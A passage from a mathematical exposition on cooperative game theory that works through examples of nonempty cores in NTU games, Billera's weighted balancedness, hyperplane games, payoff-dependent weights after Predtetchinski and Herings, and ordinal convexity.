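| Nobody | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

If traders 1, 2 and 4 trade, traders 3 and 4 can both do better by trading with each other. Traders 2 and 3 can then both gain by trading together. That leaves trader 4 with only their own shoes, and traders 1, 2 and 4 all gain by returning to the first trade. Coalitions 124, 34, 23 and trader 1 alone form a balanced collection with weights of one half, and each can secure its members their payoffs in (4, 7, 7, 7). No allocation of whole shoes gives everyone that much.

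### Other ways to restore stability

Echenique and colleagues also prove that the core is nonempty if no trader is indifferent between two different bundles and the economy satisfies a condition they call gains from trade. The condition is that, for any two coalitions and a plan for each, all their members can trade together and do at least as well as in their own coalition's plan. A trader who belongs to both coalitions is only guaranteed the worse of the two plans. One can then merge the coalitions of a balanced collection one after another until they include everybody. This argument doesn't use the weights, so the condition is much stronger than balance. It fails, for example, if traders 1 and 3 both want trader 2's only object and trader 2 would accept either of theirs. That economy is still balanced, because coalitions 12 and 23 are not a balanced collection.

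A different approach is to disregard some threats to leave. Suppose traders i and j want to abandon an allocation and trade with each other. Their objection is disregarded if it has a counterobjection, meaning that one of them would then leave the other for a third trader, with both members of the new pair at least as well off and one strictly better off. Echenique and colleagues prove that there is an allocation in which every objection by a pair has a counterobjection. They assume that more objects are always better, that no trader is indifferent between two bundles, and that any two traders can transfer utility one for one as they move between efficient trades.

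In kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors swap those donors. Transplants can't be divided, and the core can be empty even with no limit on the length of an exchange cycle. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) uses Scarf's lemma to find a stable fractional exchange, then rounds it to whole transplants. To make the rounded exchange stable, it adds altruistic donors, who give a kidney without needing one for a patient of their own.

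## Billera's game with unequal weights inside coalitions

In the balanced collections considered so far, every player has one unit of time, and a coalition takes the same share of it from each member. Billera allowed some players to have more time than others, and a coalition to take more from one member than from another. The core is still nonempty if the game is balanced in this wider sense, so the theorem covers some games that fail Scarf's condition.

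### A core that Scarf's condition misses

Billera's example has three players who cannot transfer payoff. A player alone gets 0. The table shows the most that larger groups can give their members.

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | |
| 23 | | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | | 5 |
| 123, plan A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 123, plan B | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The three players together have to choose one of the two plans, so V(N) consists of everything below (4, 3, 0) and everything below (2, 4, 3).

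Pair 13 can secure the vector (2, 0, 5), because it can give player 1 exactly 2 and player 3 exactly 5, and player 2 can secure the vector alone. These two coalitions form a partition, so Scarf's condition requires that N can secure the vector too. N cannot, because player 3 needs 5 but gets 0 under plan A and 3 under plan B. The other minimal balanced collections satisfy the condition. The remaining partitions into smaller groups allow at most (0, 0, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 3), the three pairs allow at most (2, 3, 3), and N can secure all of these.

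The core is nevertheless nonempty and contains (2, 4, 3). N can secure this vector with plan B. Pair 12 cannot block it, because player 2 would get at most 3 instead of 4. Pair 23 cannot give player 2 more than 4, and pair 13 cannot give player 1 more than 2. Plan A would leave players 2 and 3 worse off, and a player alone gets only 0. Since blocking requires a strict gain for every member, the whole core is a bent line from (2, 3, 3) through (2, 4, 3) to (2, 4, 0).

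### Balance with unequal weights

A *system of weights* π gives each member i of each coalition S a number πᵢ(S) ≥ 0. Every coalition must have at least one member with a positive weight, and in N every player's weight must be positive. A collection of coalitions is *π-balanced* if there are numbers λ(S) ≥ 0 such that, for every player i,

Σ λ(S) πᵢ(S) = πᵢ(N), adding over the coalitions S in the collection that contain i.

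A game is *π-balanced* if N can secure every payoff vector that all the coalitions in some π-balanced collection can secure. Billera proved that a game has a nonempty core if it is π-balanced for at least one system π of weights. Scarf's theorem is the case where all the weights are 1.

If πᵢ(N) is the number of hours player i has, a coalition S running at level λ(S) uses λ(S)πᵢ(S) of them. Bludov and Musin replace coalitions with more general "firms", each of which uses some combination of resources. A set of firms is balanced if the firms can run at levels that together use up exactly the resources available.

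Billera chose the weights (1, 2, 3) in N and equal weights of 1 in every smaller coalition. Player 1 then has one hour, player 2 has two and player 3 has three. The partition into 13 and 2 is no longer balanced. Pair 13 can run only for player 1's one hour at most, so player 3 has to spend the other two hours with player 2 or alone. Player 3 gets at most 3 with player 2 and 0 alone, so no balanced collection of smaller coalitions can give player 3 the payoff of 5.

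Apart from N by itself, there are six minimal balanced collections.

| Collection | Hours for each coalition | Highest payoffs that all can secure | Plan that provides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0, 0) | A or B |
| 12, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | (4, 0, 0) | A |
| 13, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2 | (2, 0, 0) | A or B |
| 23, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 1 | (0, 4, 0) | B |
| 12, 23, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | (4, 3, 0) | A |
| 13, 23 | 1, 2 | (2, 4, 3) | B |

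N can secure the vector in every row, so the game is balanced for these weights. Balancedness requires both plans, because N needs plan A to secure (4, 3, 0) and plan B to secure (2, 4, 3).

Equal weights also work for this game under a weaker test. *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores* (Bonnisseau and Iehlé, 2007) shows that one only needs to check the vectors that no coalition blocks. Any vector that both pair 13 and player 2 can secure gives player 1 at most 2 and player 2 at most 0, so pair 12 blocks it by offering them 4 and 3. The failure at (2, 0, 5) therefore does not matter.

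### A game that needs unequal weights

The third version of the pairing game fails even that weaker test. In this version, pairs 12, 23 and 31 give 2 to the player named first and 1 to the other, and a joint project of all three players gives (2, 0, 1). No coalition blocks (1, 1, 1), and every pair can secure 1 for each of its members, but the grand coalition N cannot achieve (1, 1, 1).

Suppose player 2 now has three hours, the others have one hour each, and the weights within each pair are still equal. Pairs 12 and 23 can each run for at most one hour, so player 2 has to spend at least one hour alone. Every balanced collection of smaller coalitions therefore includes the coalition of player 2 alone, so the three pairs are no longer balanced.

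Two collections allow the highest payoffs that remain. One consists of coalitions 12, 23 and 2, each running for one hour, and allows (2, 0, 1). The other consists of pair 31 running for one hour and player 2 alone for three, and allows (1, 0, 2). N can secure the first vector with the joint project and the second by splitting into pair 31 and player 2. Each vector from the other collections lies below at least one of these two, so the game is balanced for the weights (1, 3, 1).

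### What changes in the proofs

In the proof using Scarf's lemma, the weights affect only the matrix A and the vector b. The column of A for coalition S now contains πᵢ(S) instead of 1 for each member i, and entry i of b is πᵢ(N). Single-player coalitions can still have weight 1, so the first columns of A still form the identity matrix. Every column has a positive entry, which keeps the solutions of Ax = b bounded. The matrix C stays the same because it depends only on the players' preferences.

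The rest of the argument still holds. It requires every player to belong to some coalition with positive weight, so Billera assumes that all the weights in N are positive.

In the pairing game, the weights within each pair are equal, so even A stays the same, and b changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 3, 1). No two weights reach zero at the same time, so b does not need a small adjustment. The table gives the hours in brackets.

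| Stage | Feasible basis | Ordinal basis | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (1), 2 (3), 3 (1) | 2, 3, 23 | (3, 0, 0) |
| After one round | 1 (1), 2 (2), 23 (1) | 2, 12, 23 | (2, 0, 1) |
| End | 2 (1), 12 (1), 23 (1) | 2, 12, 23 | (2, 0, 1) |

When column 23 enters the feasible basis, player 3's time alone runs out before player 2's, so column 3 leaves. When column 12 enters, player 1's time alone runs out, and the two bases coincide. With equal weights, the algorithm could not stop at (2, 0, 1).

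In the covering proof, Shapley replaced each coalition's centre with a weighted average of its members' corners. Positive weights can put this average anywhere in the interior of the coalition's face. The KKMS theorem remains true wherever the averages are, because its boundary condition still works. Every point on the face of a coalition T has a label drawn from T, and the weighted average for that label also lies on the face.

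Shapley and Vohra obtain the same result from Kakutani's theorem. They replace the coalition centres with the weighted points in the map that assigns centres to each point of the simplex, and change no other step of the proof.

Shapley assumes that all weights are positive, while Billera allows some members of smaller coalitions to have weight zero. A zero weight moves a coalition's point to the boundary of its face. A limit argument extends the covering theorem to this case. We replace the zeros with small positive weights and let these shrink to zero. At each stage, the sets for some balanced collection have a point in common. Since there are only finitely many collections, one appears at infinitely many stages, and it is still balanced in the limit.

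### Two ways to write the same weights

Shapley also defines π-balance differently, requiring the weighted sum for each player to equal 1, while Billera requires it to equal πᵢ(N). Dividing player i's weight in every coalition by πᵢ(N) converts Billera's weights into Shapley's. Multiplying all the weights in one coalition by the same number makes no difference, because λ(S) can be rescaled to compensate. Bludov and Musin prove a general version of this fact and use it to scale every resource vector so that its entries add up to 1.

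For Billera's game, the conversion gives the following points.

| Coalition | Billera's weights | Divided by (1, 2, 3) | Point in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1, 1 | 1, 1/2 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| 13 | 1, 1 | 1, 1/3 | (3/4, 0, 1/4) |
| 23 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/3 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) |
| 123 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Shapley's version keeps the target at the centre of the triangle and moves the points for the pairs along the sides, while Billera's keeps those points at the midpoints and moves the target to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). In both versions, the target lies on the segment between the points for 13 and 23, so those two pairs are balanced. The target is not on the segment from the point for 13 to corner 2, so the troublesome partition into 13 and 2 is not balanced.

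Without conversion, the two definitions can disagree about whether N by itself is balanced. It always is under Billera's definition, but under Shapley's it is not when N has the weights (1, 2, 3), because no multiple of (1, 2, 3) equals (1, 1, 1). The theorem does not depend on this difference, since N can secure whatever N can secure.

### Hyperplane games

In some games the weights are part of the description of the game. In a *hyperplane game*, each coalition S divides a weighted total:

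V(S) contains every x with Σ πᵢ(S)xᵢ ≤ v(S), adding over the members i of S.

A TU game is a hyperplane game in which all the weights are 1. Billera interprets other weights as taxes. If player i receives xᵢ in coalition S, the coalition must also pay (πᵢ(S) − 1)xᵢ to someone outside the game, so πᵢ(S) − 1 is player i's tax rate in S. The rate can depend on the coalition, for example because a player has to travel farther to meet some partners than others. If the bank in the bank example kept a tenth of everything player 1 passed on, giving player 2 one unit would cost the pair 10/9, so player 2's tax rate would be 1/9.

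Hyperplane games later became useful for a different question, how to divide payoff according to the players' contributions. Maschler and Owen (1989), in *The Consistent Shapley Value for Hyperplane Games*, extended Shapley's rule from TU games to hyperplane games. Hart, in *On Prize Games*, gives a simple model that generates hyperplane games and notes that they also appear in several approaches to the same question for general NTU games.

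Taxes can create a core by making it more expensive to leave. Take the division game, in which any pair can share 1 and all three players can share K. Suppose that player 1 pays a tax of 100% in pair 12, player 2 does in pair 23 and player 3 does in pair 31, while N pays no tax. To prevent the pairs from blocking, a payoff vector has to satisfy

2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, 2x₃ + x₁ ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities with weights of 1/3 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, so K must be at least 1. An equal division is then stable, because it gives each player at least 1/3. Without the taxes, the core is empty for K below 3/2.

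Scarf's condition fails in this taxed game however large K is. Pair 12 and player 3 can secure (−t, 1 + 2t, 0) for any t, and the total, 1 + t, exceeds K if t is large enough. With the tax weights, the partition into 12 and 3 is not balanced, because pair 12 uses twice as much of player 1's time as of player 2's, so player 2 has time left over.

### Why the condition is exact for hyperplane games

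Every hyperplane game with a nonempty core is balanced for its own weights, so Billera's condition is both necessary and sufficient for these games. The proof uses linear programming duality, as Bondareva's did for TU games.

A payoff vector that no coalition smaller than N blocks has to satisfy Σ πᵢ(S)xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every such coalition S. Let m be the smallest weighted total Σ πᵢ(N)xᵢ that allows this. By duality, m is also the largest value of

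Σ λ(S)v(S), where λ(S) ≥ 0 and Σ λ(S)πᵢ(S) = πᵢ(N) for every player i.

Both problems have feasible solutions, since high enough payoffs satisfy every coalition and the single players always form a π-balanced collection. If v(N) is at least m, N can afford a vector that no smaller coalition blocks, and raising payoffs until N has used its whole total gives a core vector. If v(N) is less than m, there is no such vector. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when

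Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for every π-balanced collection of smaller coalitions.

This inequality is equivalent to π-balancedness. The argument is the same as the one showing that the two definitions of balance agree for TU games, except that each payoff xᵢ in coalition S is multiplied by πᵢ(S).

Billera's own proof uses a theorem on when linear inequalities have a solution, a form of the same duality. The covering theorem in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* is stated for any vectors and any target in the cone they generate, so it also gives the duality used here.

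### Games where only N divides a weighted total

Billera extended the equivalence to games in which only V(N) has to be a half-space, with a positive weight for every player. The other feasible sets can have any convex shape. Billera justifies convexity by lotteries. A coalition that can secure two payoff vectors can also randomize between them and secure any weighted average as an expected payoff.

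**Half-space theorem.** Such a game has a nonempty core if and only if some weights for the smaller coalitions, together with the weights that define V(N), make the game balanced.

One direction is Billera's general theorem. For the other, start with a core vector x. A smaller coalition S cannot block x, so x is not in the interior of V(S). Because V(S) is convex, a hyperplane separates the two. It gives weights πᵢ(S), not all zero, and a number v(S) such that

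Σ πᵢ(S)yᵢ ≤ v(S) ≤ Σ πᵢ(S)xᵢ for every y in V(S).

None of the weights can be negative. If πᵢ(S) were negative, lowering yᵢ would raise the left side without limit, while the vector would stay in V(S) because V(S) is comprehensive.

We enlarge each V(S) to the whole half-space on its side of the hyperplane, which gives a hyperplane game. S still cannot block x, so this game has a nonempty core and is balanced for the weights just found. The smaller coalitions can secure no more in the original game than in the enlarged one, so the original game is balanced too.

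To see which weights this produces, keep the pairs of the pairing game, and let N divide a total of 3 in which each unit for player 2 costs 3:

x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3.

N can secure (2, 0, 1) but not (1, 1, 1), which would require 5. At the core vector (2, 0, 1), the hyperplane for pair 12 is x₁ = 2, which puts all of that pair's weight on player 1. The hyperplane for pair 23 is x₃ = 1, which puts it all on player 3. For pair 31, one can use x₁ = 1, which puts it all on player 1. In each pair, the member with all the weight has no reason to leave. Player 2 would gladly join either of the others but has weight zero in both pairs, which is possible only because Billera allows zero weights.

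With these weights, pair 12 can use all of player 1's time and pair 23 all of player 3's, for a weighted total of 2 + 1 = 3. This equals the total N can divide, so the game is only just balanced.

The proof relies on a single set of weights that describes V(N) everywhere. If the frontier of V(N) bends, a game can have a nonempty core without being balanced for any fixed weights, as Billera's second example shows.

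### What the choice of weights means

The definition of the core contains no weights, so choosing π does not require deciding whose interests count more. The core is the same whichever system of weights one uses to prove that it is nonempty. Failing to find suitable weights proves that the core is empty only in classes of games such as those above.

Several systems can work for the same game. In Billera's example, a system with equal weights in the smaller coalitions works if, in N, player 3 has more weight than player 1 and player 2 has less than the other two combined. The weights (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both satisfy this, although they rank players 1 and 2 in opposite orders.

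The size of a weight also depends on the units of payoff. If we measure player 2's payoff in units half as large, all of player 2's payoff numbers double, and in a hyperplane game player 2's weight halves in every coalition. We can choose each player's unit so that any weights in N become (1, 1, 1), the normalization in Shapley's version. The weights matter only through how their proportions differ from one coalition to another.

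In a hyperplane game, a large weight means that each unit of the player's payoff uses up more of what the coalition can distribute. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for non-emptiness of the core*, describe the weights as the power or weight of each player within a coalition. "Power" is misleading if it suggests a claim to a larger payoff. In the third version of the pairing game, player 2 has three of the five hours and gets nothing in the only core vector.

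Bonnisseau and Iehlé interpret the weights as rates of transfer, which fits these games better. In the taxed pair 12, where 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, player 2 gains two units for every unit that player 1 gives up. These rates describe what the coalition can do, and in a hyperplane game one can read them directly from the feasible sets.

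## A game that has a core but no system of weights

Billera's second example from 1968 has a nonempty core but is not balanced for any fixed weights. In 2004 Predtetchinski and Herings found a form of balancedness that covers every game with a nonempty core, by letting the weights depend on the payoff vector.

### A cap on each partner's pay

In Predtetchinski and Herings's version of the example, players 1 and 2 can divide a total of 2 between them. If player 3 joins, players 1 and 2 can get at most 1 each, and player 3 can get at most 0. Every other coalition can give its members at most 0 each. In symbols, V(12) contains every x with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and V(N) contains every x with x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 0.

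Pair 12 will leave unless players 1 and 2 get at least 2 between them. The grand coalition N can give each of them at most 1, so each gets exactly 1. Player 3 will leave if given less than 0, and N cannot give player 3 more than 0. The core therefore contains only (1, 1, 0).

Now suppose a fixed system of weights makes the game balanced. We can choose each player's unit of time so that everyone has one hour. Then only the weights in pair 12 matter, and there are three cases.

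- If the pair uses equal amounts of its members' time, the coalitions 12 and 3 are balanced. Both can secure (2, 0, 0), but N cannot.
- If it uses more of player 1's time, player 2 has time left over, and the coalitions 12, 2 and 3 are balanced. All three can secure (2, 0, 0).
- If it uses more of player 2's time, the coalitions 12, 1 and 3 are balanced. All three can secure (0, 2, 0), but N cannot.

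In his argument, Billera mentioned only the partition into 12 and 3. Predtetchinski and Herings added the other two cases. Checking only the vectors that no coalition blocks does not help either, because they include (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0).

No single system of weights can exclude both (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Among the coalitions that can secure (2, 0, 0), only pair 12 contains player 1, so a balanced collection of them must use all of player 1's time in that pair. It can't do so if the pair uses up player 2's time first, so excluding (2, 0, 0) requires the pair to take more time from player 2 than from player 1. Excluding (0, 2, 0) requires it to take more from player 1.

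Bonnisseau and Iehlé found the same conflict in a game where V(N) is a half-space. Each player can get 1 alone, and N can divide a total of 3. A pair can give one member 2, but then the other gets at most 1. The core contains only (1, 1, 1). If pair 23 takes at least as much time from player 2 as from player 3, coalitions 1, 3 and 23 are balanced and can each secure (1, 2, 1). Otherwise coalitions 1, 2 and 23 are balanced and can each secure (1, 1, 2). N can achieve neither payoff, because each totals 4, so no system of weights works. The half-space theorem does not apply because the pairs' feasible sets are not convex.

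### Weights that depend on the payoff vector

Predtetchinski and Herings assign a nonempty convex set Π(x) of systems of weights to each payoff vector x. They scale the weights in every coalition to add up to 1 and allow zero weights, even in N. The assignment must also have a *closed graph*, which means that if vectors xᵏ approach x, and systems πᵏ from Π(xᵏ) approach π, then π belongs to Π(x).

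A game is *Π-balanced* if N can secure x whenever all the coalitions in some collection can secure x and the collection is balanced for some π in Π(x). Billera's condition is the case where Π(x) contains only one system, which is the same for every x.

In the game with the core vector (1, 1, 0), we can give a weight of 2/3 to the member of pair 12 with the lower payoff and 1/3 to the other member. If their payoffs are equal, Π(x) includes every way of dividing the weight between them. The members of every other coalition have equal weights.

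At (2, 0, 0), pair 12 now uses two minutes of player 2's time for every minute of player 1's. When player 2's hour runs out, player 1 still has half an hour, and has to spend it alone or with player 3. Neither of those coalitions can give player 1 more than 0, so no balanced collection of smaller coalitions can secure (2, 0, 0).

The same reasoning works for any vector x that a balanced collection of smaller coalitions can secure. Smaller coalitions other than 12 give each member at most 0. Player 3 always needs one of these other coalitions, so x₃ is at most 0. If x₁ > x₂, player 1 has time left over from the pair and must spend it in another coalition, so x₁ is at most 0 and x₂ is lower still. The case x₂ > x₁ is symmetric. If x₁ = x₂, each is at most 1, because the pair has only 2 to divide. N can therefore secure x, and the game is Π-balanced.

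Π(x) has to include several systems of weights when x₁ = x₂. Vectors with slightly unequal payoffs can approach x from either side, so for Π to have a closed graph, Π(x) must include both a system that gives player 1 a weight of 2/3 and one that gives player 1 a weight of 1/3. Since Π(x) must also be convex, it has to include every system between these two.

### From Π-balancedness to a core vector

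The proof that a Π-balanced game has a nonempty core uses the covering from Shapley's proof. Each point a of the simplex gives a payoff vector p(a) that no coalition blocks, and the labels of a are the coalitions that can secure p(a). We also attach the weights Π(p(a)) to a. Since p is continuous, these weights still have a closed graph.

What we need is a version of the KKMS theorem in which some point's labels are balanced for weights attached to that same point. Predtetchinski and Herings obtain it from Kakutani's theorem, on the model of Herings (1996), in *An Extremely Simple Proof of the K-K-M-S Theorem*. One way to carry this out is to let three things vary together: the point a, a system of weights π, and levels λ(S) for the coalitions, which add up to 1. Define

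gᵢ = πᵢ(N) − Σ λ(S)πᵢ(S), adding over the coalitions S that contain i.

This is the part of player i's time that the coalitions leave unused, or, if negative, the amount by which they exceed it. The numbers gᵢ add up to 0. The map replaces each coordinate aᵢ by

(aᵢ + max(gᵢ, 0)) / (1 + Σⱼ max(gⱼ, 0)),

and it replaces π by any system attached to a, and λ by any levels that are positive only for labels of a. Each of these choices forms a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem gives a triple (a, π, λ) that belongs to its own image.

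Let E be the sum of the terms max(gⱼ, 0). For this triple, aᵢE = max(gᵢ, 0) for every player i. If the gᵢ were not all zero, E would be positive, so gᵢ would be positive for every player with aᵢ > 0. In Shapley's covering, the labels on a face contain only that face's players, so a player with aᵢ = 0 belongs to none of the labels at a and has gᵢ = πᵢ(N) ≥ 0. The gᵢ would then add up to more than 0, which is impossible. So every gᵢ is zero, and the coalitions with positive levels are balanced for π.

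All these coalitions can secure p(a). By Π-balancedness N can secure it too, and since no coalition blocks p(a), it is in the core.

### From a core vector to the weights

For the converse, suppose x* is a core vector. Given any payoff vector x and any coalition S, raise or lower the payoffs of all members of S by the same amount until they reach the frontier of V(S). Call the result F(S, x). Predtetchinski and Herings let Π(x) contain the systems of weights for which every coalition S satisfies

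Σ πᵢ(S)Fᵢ(S, x) = Σ πᵢ(S)Fᵢ(S, x*), adding over the members i of S.

Such weights exist because both vectors lie on the frontier of V(S), so neither gives every member of S strictly more than the other. The difference between the two weighted totals is therefore zero for some choice of weights. The solutions form a convex set because the equation is linear in the weights, and the graph is closed because F is continuous in x.

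To show that the game is Π-balanced, suppose a collection is balanced for some π in Π(x), and all its coalitions can secure x. Write π(S)·x for the weighted total of the members' payoffs. For each coalition S in the collection,

π(S)·x ≤ π(S)·F(S, x) = π(S)·F(S, x*) ≤ π(S)·x*.

The first inequality holds because S can secure x, and the last because S cannot block x*. Multiplying by the balancing weights and adding gives π(N)·x ≤ π(N)·x*. The core vector x* is on the frontier of V(N), so its weighted total equals that of F(N, x). If N could not secure x, F(N, x) would give every player less than x does, so its weighted total would be less than π(N)·x, which is a contradiction. Therefore N can secure x.

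In Billera's game, this construction gives different weights from the ones we chose by hand. It excludes x = (2, 0, 0) by changing the weights in N instead of those in the pair. Pair 12 is already on its frontier at x, and the equation 2π₁ = π₁ + π₂ gives its members equal weights. Lowering everyone's payoff by 1 brings x to the frontier of V(N) at (1, −1, −1). This vector and (1, 1, 0) have the same weighted total only if all of N's weight is on player 1. A balanced collection would then have to use only player 1's time, but pair 12 always uses player 2's time as well.

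### Billera's condition for convex games

If all feasible sets are convex, one can keep the weights of the smaller coalitions fixed. Billera's condition uses the *support function* of V(S), written h(S, p), which is the largest total that S can reach when payoffs count with weights p. It requires each coalition S smaller than N to have nonnegative weights b(S), not all zero, for which h(S, b(S)) is finite. These weights must satisfy

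Σ λ(S)h(S, b(S)) ≤ h(N, α) whenever λ(S) ≥ 0 and Σ λ(S)b(S) = α.

Here α can be any combination of the coalitions' weights. Fixed systems π allow only one target, the weights in N.

In the game with the core vector (1, 1, 0), let b(12) = (1, 1, 0), and let every other coalition have all its weight on one of its members. Pair 12 can then reach a weighted total of 2 and the others 0, while N can reach α₁ + α₂. If pair 12 has level λ, the left side is 2λ. The right side is at least as large because the pair contributes λ to both α₁ and α₂. The condition holds because it only compares weighted totals and doesn't require N to secure (2, 0, 0).

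The weights b(S) let the linear inequality b(S)·x ≥ h(S, b(S)) replace the requirement that S not block x. If no vector in V(N) satisfied all these inequalities, a hyperplane would separate V(N) from the vectors that satisfy them. By linear programming duality, its weights would give an α that violates the condition. Conversely, if x* is in the core, hyperplanes separating it from the sets V(S) give suitable weights b(S).

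In a TU game, h(S, b(S)) is finite only if all members of S have equal weights, and the condition becomes the Bondareva–Shapley inequality. Bonnisseau and Iehlé show that Billera's condition also implies their version of balance with varying weights. They keep the weights b(S) constant and let the weights in N follow the direction of the frontier of V(N).

### Whether the exact condition is easier to check

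Predtetchinski and Herings's theorem characterizes the games with a nonempty core, but it doesn't provide an easier test. Their construction of Π needs a core vector, and with that vector one can show that the core is nonempty without using weights, by checking that N can secure the vector and that no coalition blocks it. Without a core vector, one has to search through all possible assignments Π, because if one assignment fails, another may still work.

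The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is more useful for showing that a core is empty. A TU game has finitely many minimal balanced collections, and if the game violates the inequality for any one of them, its core is empty. Π-balancedness has no comparable list of conditions to check.

Even in a game known to be balanced, a core vector can be hard to find. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) considers finitely generated games in which N can secure exactly the vectors that balanced collections can secure. These games satisfy Scarf's condition by construction, but finding a core vector in them is still PPAD-complete.

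Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen (1987) gave an earlier, more complicated exact condition. It uses fixed weights and an acyclic ranking of the coalitions with single players at the bottom. A balanced collection is tested only at vectors that no coalition ranked below a member of the collection can block. A game has a nonempty core exactly when enlarging the feasible sets of its smaller coalitions, with V(N) unchanged, can produce a game that passes this test or is a limit of games that do.

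Billera's game fails the test unless it is enlarged, because no coalition blocks (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0). Predtetchinski and Herings enlarge it by letting players 1 and 2 each secure a payoff of 1 alone, and they rank the single players below pair 12. A collection that includes pair 12 then needs testing only at vectors that give players 1 and 2 at least 1 each. The pair can secure this only if both get exactly 1, so only (1, 1, 0) is left to test, and N can secure it.

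Predtetchinski and Herings argue that their condition is better because it applies directly to the original game, without auxiliary games or sequences. It is simpler to state, but in this example the auxiliary game gives players 1 and 2 exactly their core payoffs, so both methods rely on knowing those payoffs. Bonnisseau and Iehlé simplify the older condition by dropping the ranking and testing only vectors that no coalition blocks, but their version still needs the auxiliary game and the sequence.

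Varying weights have proved more useful for choosing among core vectors. Bonnisseau and Iehlé show that, for some core vector x, the coalitions that can secure x are balanced for the weights assigned to x. Choosing a target other than the weights in N can also pick out core vectors with particular features. Iehlé (2004) derives four such selections in *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games*. *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* (2026) also describes the result as a method of core selection.

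One of Iehlé's selections is the *partnered core*. In a partnered vector, if player i needs player j to get i's payoff, then j also needs i to get j's. Suppose two players can divide 1 if they cooperate, and each gets 0 alone. The vector (1, 0) is in the core but isn't partnered, because player 1 needs player 2, who could get 0 alone. Every division that gives both players a positive payoff is partnered.

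Philip Reny and Myrna Wooders proved that balanced games have a partnered core vector. They measured how much each player depends on the others, treated these amounts as debts, and found a core vector where the debts cancel. In the example, each player would lose their whole payoff without the other, so the debts cancel only at (1/2, 1/2). The vector chosen this way depends on the payoff scales. If we double player 2's payoffs, the debts cancel when player 1 has 2/3 of the original total.

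### Ordinal convexity

Another sufficient condition can be checked from the feasible sets alone, without weights. A game is *ordinally convex* if, for any two coalitions S and T, every payoff vector feasible for both is also feasible for their intersection or their union. If S and T are disjoint, it must be feasible for the union. Peleg and Sudhölter (2015), in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*, credit the condition to Vilkov (1977). Greenberg's *Cores of Convex Games Without Side Payments* (1985) gives a short, direct proof that such games have a nonempty core.

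The division game, where each pair can share 1 and N can share K, shows how demanding ordinal convexity is. Suppose pairs 12 and 13 can both secure x, but player 1 alone cannot. Then x₁ is positive, and x₂ and x₃ are each at most 1 − x₁, so the total can be arbitrarily close to 2. Ordinal convexity requires N to be able to secure every such x, so K must be at least 2, although the core is nonempty whenever K is at least 3/2.

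Csóka, Herings and colleagues (2010), in *Convex and Exact Games with Non-transferable Utility*, discuss an example in which some payoffs cannot be transferred. A player alone gets 0. Pair 12 can give player 2 up to 2 but player 1 nothing, pair 13 can divide 1, pair 23 gets nothing, and N can divide 2. The game is ordinally convex because whenever two coalitions can both secure a payoff vector, their union or their intersection can secure it too. A vector that pairs 12 and 13 can both secure gives player 1 at most 0, so player 1 can secure it alone. A vector that two players can each secure alone gives both of them at most 0, so their pair can secure it. Any other two coalitions, neither of which contains the other, have union N, and a vector that both can secure has a total of at most 2, so N can secure it.

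Greenberg's method removes one player at a time. Suppose player 3 gets the solo payoff of 0 and leaves. The other two have 2 to divide. Player 1 can still cooperate with player 3, but must offer more than 0, so player 1 can secure any payoff below 1. Player 2 can secure only 0. The core of this smaller game consists of the divisions from (1, 1) to (2, 0), and adding player 3's payoff gives core vectors from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0) in the original game. In general, the smaller game is again ordinally convex, so one can repeat the step until one player remains.

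Csóka and colleagues use the same induction to prove that every coalition S in an ordinally convex game has a core vector on the frontier of V(S), where S gets no more than it could secure on its own. In the example, (1, 1, 0) is such a vector for pair 13. Their result implies that every subgame also has a nonempty core. They list applications including a model of public goods and a production economy with increasing returns to scale.

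With three players, ordinal convexity implies Scarf's condition. If all three pairs can secure x, then applying ordinal convexity to pairs 12 and 13 shows that player 1 or N can secure x too. If player 1 can, applying it to player 1 and pair 23 shows that N can. Partitions involve only disjoint coalitions, so ordinal convexity covers them directly. Billera's game is not ordinally convex, because pair 12 and player 3 can each secure (2, 0, 0) but N cannot.

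Rescaling a player's payoffs does not affect ordinal convexity, which depends only on which coalitions can secure the same vector. In 1981 William Sharkey introduced a different generalization of convexity, which adds the payoffs that players receive in different coalitions. With outsiders' payoffs set to 0, a game is *cardinally convex* if, for all coalitions S and T, the sum of any vector from S and any vector from T can be matched by the sum of a vector from S ∩ T and a vector from S ∪ T. Peleg and Sudhölter note that cardinal convexity guarantees a nonempty core if V(N) is convex. *A cardinal convex game with empty core* shows that the core can be empty without that assumption.

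## Games in which coalitions can threaten outsiders

Even when an NTU game has an empty core, its fractional core is nonempty. Shapley's covering argument shows, without assuming the game is balanced, that there is a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced collection can secure. This result depends on each coalition controlling only its own members' payoffs. If a coalition can also punish outsiders, such a vector may not exist.

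### What remains when the core is empty

Bludov and Musin illustrate the fractional core with their game of losses, in which pairs 12, 13 and 23 lose 22, 28 and 32 respectively. When the joint loss of all three players is 35, the core contains (−8, −12, −15). At a joint loss of 41, the only core vector is (−9, −13, −19), and at 100 the core is empty. However, (−9, −13, −19) is still in the fractional core at 100, because all three pairs can still secure it and no coalition has gained options.

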